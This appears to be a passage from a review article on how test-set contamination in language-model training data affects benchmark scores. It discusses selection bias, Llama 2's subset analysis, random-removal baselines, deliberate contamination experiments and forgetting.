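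Benchmarks often draw on several sources, some more common on the web than others. For example, *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of English-French models, notes that HellaSwag's items come from WikiHow guides and from captions in the video dataset ActivityNet. It says that many WikiHow pages are probably in web-crawled training data. If so, a matching rule would flag mostly WikiHow items, and any score gap between flagged and unflagged items would partly reflect the difference between guides and captions.

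This matters because HellaSwag has some of the largest estimated effects, including an EPG of about 14 points for Llama 3. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a study of how to build training sets, checked such an estimate by retraining. Leaving flagged items out of the scoring generally made little difference, but HellaSwag was a notable exception. Even so, the HellaSwag score did not fall when the researchers removed the matching text from the training data and trained again. Both results would make sense if the flagged items were easier, although the removal may have missed reworded copies.

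The bias can also hide or reverse a gain. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) gives LLaMA 7B's scores on three benchmarks, grouped by whether the test items appeared online. On all three, the model scored lower on items that appeared with their answers than on clean items (70.9% against 76.3% on one benchmark). Exposure to correct answers is unlikely to have lowered its scores.

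Splitting a benchmark by date has the same weakness. In *Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?* (2025), OpenAI's o3-mini did worse on programming problems from after its training cutoff than on earlier ones. But the later problems were harder, with an average path through the program of 289 statements, up from 220. Three of four other models showed a similar drop, though most models in the study had later cutoffs. Comparing several models on the same two groups, as Google's researchers did with Google Translate, is an easy way to estimate the difference in difficulty.

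### Llama 2's four subsets

Meta tried to address the problem in 2023. *Llama 2* acknowledges that clean and contaminated subsets may not represent the whole benchmark, and sets a stricter condition for concluding that contamination raised a score. Meta calculated the share of each item's tokens that lay in long matching runs, then formed four overlapping subsets. These are the results for the 70-billion-parameter model on two benchmarks, the second being the humanities part of MMLU:

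| Subset | Tokens matched | HellaSwag items | HellaSwag score | MMLU-Humanities items | MMLU-Humanities score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Under 20% | 7,391 | 80.0 | 3,996 | 62.2 |
| Not clean | 20% or more | 2,651 | 89.5 | 709 | 82.7 |
| Not dirty | Under 80% | 9,194 | 81.6 | 4,185 | 62.7 |
| Dirty | 80% or more | 848 | 92.2 | 520 | 85.8 |

If contamination helps, a model should score lower on the clean items than on the rest, and higher on the dirty items than on the rest. Meta required all four subset scores to differ from the benchmark average by more than two standard errors. Only these two benchmarks met this condition, with a small resulting effect on the 70B model's overall MMLU score.

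Requiring all four scores to agree reduces the risk of relying on a chance result in one subset, but it doesn't remove selection bias. If heavily matched items are easier, all four scores shift in the expected direction without any gain from exposure. If they are harder, the test can miss a real gain. *Llama 2* also concludes that the 70B model benefited more from exposure than the 7B model. This fits the results on MMLU-Humanities, where the gap between dirty and clean items is 24 points for the larger model and 16 for the smaller, but not those on HellaSwag, where the gaps are 12 and 13.

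Jiang and colleagues used Llama 2's categories to test small models that they had contaminated on purpose. Even when they inserted the test items with their answers into the training data, the models did not clearly do better on the dirty items.

### Comparing with random removal

Removing any group of items shifts a score by chance, especially when the benchmark is small. Udandarao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining*, measured this shift for a model that answers spoken questions. They recorded the score after removing the flagged items, then removed the same number of items at random 100 times and counted how often the score fell at least as far.

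The PaLM 2 report includes 12 such comparisons, covering three benchmarks and four versions of the model trained on different mixtures of data. Only one drop was statistically significant at the 1% level. Removing the 23 flagged items from a 300-question benchmark lowered the score from 50.3% to 48.0%, while random removal left the average at 50.3%.

This baseline can detect smaller effects than Singh and colleagues' measure, under which the same drop is only about 0.8 standard errors. The full and clean scores share 277 of the 300 questions, so they mostly rise and fall together, and the difference between them is much less noisy than either score.

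The published scores also show how each version did on the 23 flagged questions. The three versions trained on the dataset that contained 20 of these questions answered 16, 17 and 18 of the 23 correctly. The version trained without that dataset answered 14 correctly, although it did much better on the benchmark overall. This suggests that exposure had a real effect, but the difference is only two to four questions.

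The baseline is not useful when very few items are flagged. Another benchmark had four flagged items out of 1,000, and the model answered about 43% of all its questions correctly. At that rate, it would answer four randomly chosen questions all correctly about 3% of the time, so no result on that benchmark could have been significant at the 1% level. Random removal also cannot explain why a flagged group scores higher. Udandarao and colleagues acknowledge that finding the reason would require retraining.

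### Planting test items in the training data

Random assignment removes selection bias because it makes seen and unseen items equally hard on average. In *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) propose that developers insert some test items into the training data at known rates. The developers can then learn how the model's word probabilities differ between seen and unseen items, and use that difference to correct scores on other items.

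Their method needs two estimates for each item: the probability that it was in the training data, and the probability that the model would have answered it correctly anyway. They take the second from another language model's confidence in the right answer. If an item was probably in the training data, the predicted result gets most of the weight. Suppose the model answers correctly, the chance that it saw the item is 90%, and its chance of success without exposure is 40%. The item then counts as 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.46 of a correct answer.

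Wei and colleagues tested several corrections on two 8-billion-parameter models. Both were trained on the same 500 billion tokens, but one was also trained on test items from five benchmarks, with each item inserted between 1 and 256 times. The researchers used the other model's score on the same items as the true score. They repeatedly drew test sets of 500 items, 30% of which were in the contaminated model's training data.

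In the random regime, the seen items were as hard as the rest. In the difficulty-dependent regime, the researchers chose which items to repeat heavily by whether they were easy, medium or hard for the uncontaminated model. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) on MMLU in percentage points.

| Method | Random, 1 copy | Random, 16 copies | Random, 64 or 256 copies | Easy items seen | Medium items seen | Hard items seen |
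|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.8 | 6.4 | 13.1 | 0.5 | 10.3 | 29.2 |
| Drop flagged items, threshold with largest EPG | 7.4 | 4.3 | 2.1 | 14.8 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
| Combine both estimates | 2.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 11.2 | 2.0 | 15.4 |

The second row chooses the threshold by the EPG, as Singh and colleagues do, but flags items by the model's word probabilities instead of by matching text. This removes most of the inflation when there are many copies and exposure is random. With a single copy, it does more harm than good, because choosing the threshold with the largest EPG biases the estimate upwards.

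Dropping flagged items gives the wrong score when the items the model saw are the hard ones or the easy ones. If the model saw the hard items, the remaining ones are easier than the full test, so the corrected score is still too high. If it saw the easy items, it would have answered most of them correctly anyway, so the uncorrected score is almost right and dropping those items makes it too low. The combined method also has errors of 11 to 15 points in these cases, because it imperfectly predicts what the model would have answered without having seen the items.

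About ten planted items were enough to calibrate the estimate of whether the model had seen an item, and planted Wikipedia passages often worked about as well as test items. But the estimate of what the model would have answered needed several hundred items. The method barely distinguishes items seen once from unseen ones, and the researchers tested it only on exact copies. A developer also has to plant the items before training, so the method cannot be applied to a model already trained without them.

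### Experiments that expose models on purpose

A controlled contamination experiment measures the gain directly by training otherwise matched models with and without the test items. Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues did this for translation in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* (2025), with models of 1 and 8 billion parameters trained on 325 billion tokens. They removed the roughly 10% of test items that already overlapped the training data. They then continued training from saved checkpoints of the clean models with test items mixed in, varying the number of copies (1, 10 or 100), when the items were added, and whether they included the source sentence, its reference translation or both.

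Exposure to source and translation together always raised scores, by up to about 9 BLEU points for the smaller model and 30 for the larger. Exposure to only one side had smaller and less consistent effects. To check whether the models had improved at translation in general, the researchers tested them on the following year's test set, which was not in the training data. After exposure to both sides, average scores rose by up to 26 points more on the contaminated set than on the clean one. After exposure to only one side, scores changed by almost the same amount on both sets.

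A matching rule that does not record which side of an example matched therefore mixes harmful exposure with nearly harmless exposure. This may be why *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports no gain on SQuAD despite heavy overlap, since a passage without its questions and answers exposes the model to only one side.

Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024), in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, tested summarisation, the task behind PaLM 2's figures, on three datasets, including XSum. They trained GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019, on the test articles and summaries, then fine-tuned it on separate training examples. For comparison, they trained other copies of the model on an equal number of similar articles and summaries that were not in the test. Both groups usually beat a model that had only been fine-tuned, and by about the same amount. The gain seems to have come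 from practice on similar material rather than memory of the test items. As in the MuSR experiments, the EPG would largely miss such a gain.

On all three datasets, models exposed to the test summaries without the articles did worse than the model that was only fine-tuned. A match in a reference summary may therefore matter less than it seems, at least for a small model. Larger models memorise more, so these results do not rule out a bigger effect in a model the size of PaLM 2.

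Google tested much larger models in *Gemini* (2023). It gave the finished Gemini Pro and Gemini Ultra models 100 extra training steps on website extracts corresponding to HellaSwag's training set. With one worked example in the prompt, their accuracy on the validation set then reached 89.6% and 96.0%. The scores Google reports without the extra training, 84.7% and 87.8%, used ten worked examples, so the differences of 5 and 8 points only roughly measure the gain. Because the extracts did not correspond to the scored items, the test shows how much closely related text can raise scores, not how much the models recalled.

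For coding, Google compared scores on the public test HumanEval with scores on Natural2Code, a new test that it had kept off the web. GPT-4 scored 7 points higher on Natural2Code than on HumanEval, and GPT-3.5 scored 14 points higher, so the new test may be easier. Gemini Ultra scored about the same on both (74.4% on HumanEval and 74.9% on Natural2Code), as one would expect if exposure had raised its HumanEval score. But the GPT-4 figure for HumanEval was OpenAI's own, so differences in model versions and prompts could also explain why Gemini showed no similar rise.

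### When exposure has little effect

The main evidence that exposure can be harmless comes from Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues' *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024). They trained models of up to 1.6 billion parameters and inserted questions from seven benchmarks at random positions in the training data, between 4 and 144 times each. They held back 10,000 other questions with the same mix of benchmarks, and removed near-duplicates so that learning one question would not help with another.

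Exposure had a large effect on models trained with about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio recommended by the Chinchilla scaling laws. The 1.6-billion-parameter model scored 52% on the held-back questions, 68% on those it had seen four times and 95% on those it had seen 144 times. More training data weakened the effect. In a 124-million-parameter model, 12 copies of each question added 18 points at twice the Chinchilla ratio but had no measurable effect at 15 times the ratio.

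A model can forget benchmark questions as it trains on new text. Bordt and colleagues inserted questions during a short stretch of a small model's training, then continued with new text. After about 12.5 billion more tokens, five times the Chinchilla amount for that model, they found no remaining gain, even from questions inserted 144 times. When they repeated the same 100 million tokens instead of using new text, part of the effect persisted.

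OLMo-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, showed similar forgetting. Training on four copies of each question raised its accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared. The model had no significant advantage left on two benchmarks, and an advantage of about 2 points on HellaSwag and PIQA. For Llama 3 405B, the researchers could only estimate forgetting from the training settings. Their estimate suggested that the model had probably forgotten the first 10% of its data.

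These results are compatible with the large gains in translation. Kocyigit and colleagues also found that gains faded with further training, and both studies found the strongest effects when copies were spread throughout training. The 8-billion-parameter translation model was trained on only about 40 tokens per parameter, while the smaller one was trained on about 325. That difference and model size may each explain part of the gap between the two models' gains.

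Forgetting is not always complete. In a follow-up experiment, *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) found that questions inserted 144 times still had a significant effect after the same relative amount of further training. Questions inserted the fewest times also appeared to have an effect, while those inserted an intermediate number of times did not. The researchers suspected that the groups of questions differed in difficulty, so selection bias may have affected even this planned experiment.

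Other studies also report small effects. *Contamination Means Overestimation?* (2025) tested several kinds of contamination in programming tasks and concluded that it does not always inflate scores. *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection* (2025) retrained models after removing text that shared 13-grams with the benchmarks. English scores fell slightly. French scores stayed about the same with the paper's own dataset and rose with the comparison dataset, which suggests that differences this small may be due to chance.

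A small measured effect is therefore most likely to be accurate when the model saw a few copies early in a long training run on mostly new text, or saw passages without their answers. It is also plausible when the model would have answered the items correctly anyway or could not learn from them. Kocyigit and colleagues found no gain in three languages that they had left out of the rest of the training data, even when the model trained on 100 copies of the test items.

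Some current models do not fit those conditions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes base models (models without later instruction training) that answer one HumanEval problem and then write out the next ones in order. The researchers counted a problem as leaked only if the model reproduced both its full statement and the reference solution. By this measure, MiMo-V2.5-Base leaked 73.8% of HumanEval, compared with 9.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base and 6.7% for Hy3-preview-Base. MiMo-V2.5-Base has therefore not forgotten most of the test. These rates do not show how many points each model gained, however, since it might have solved many of the problems anyway.
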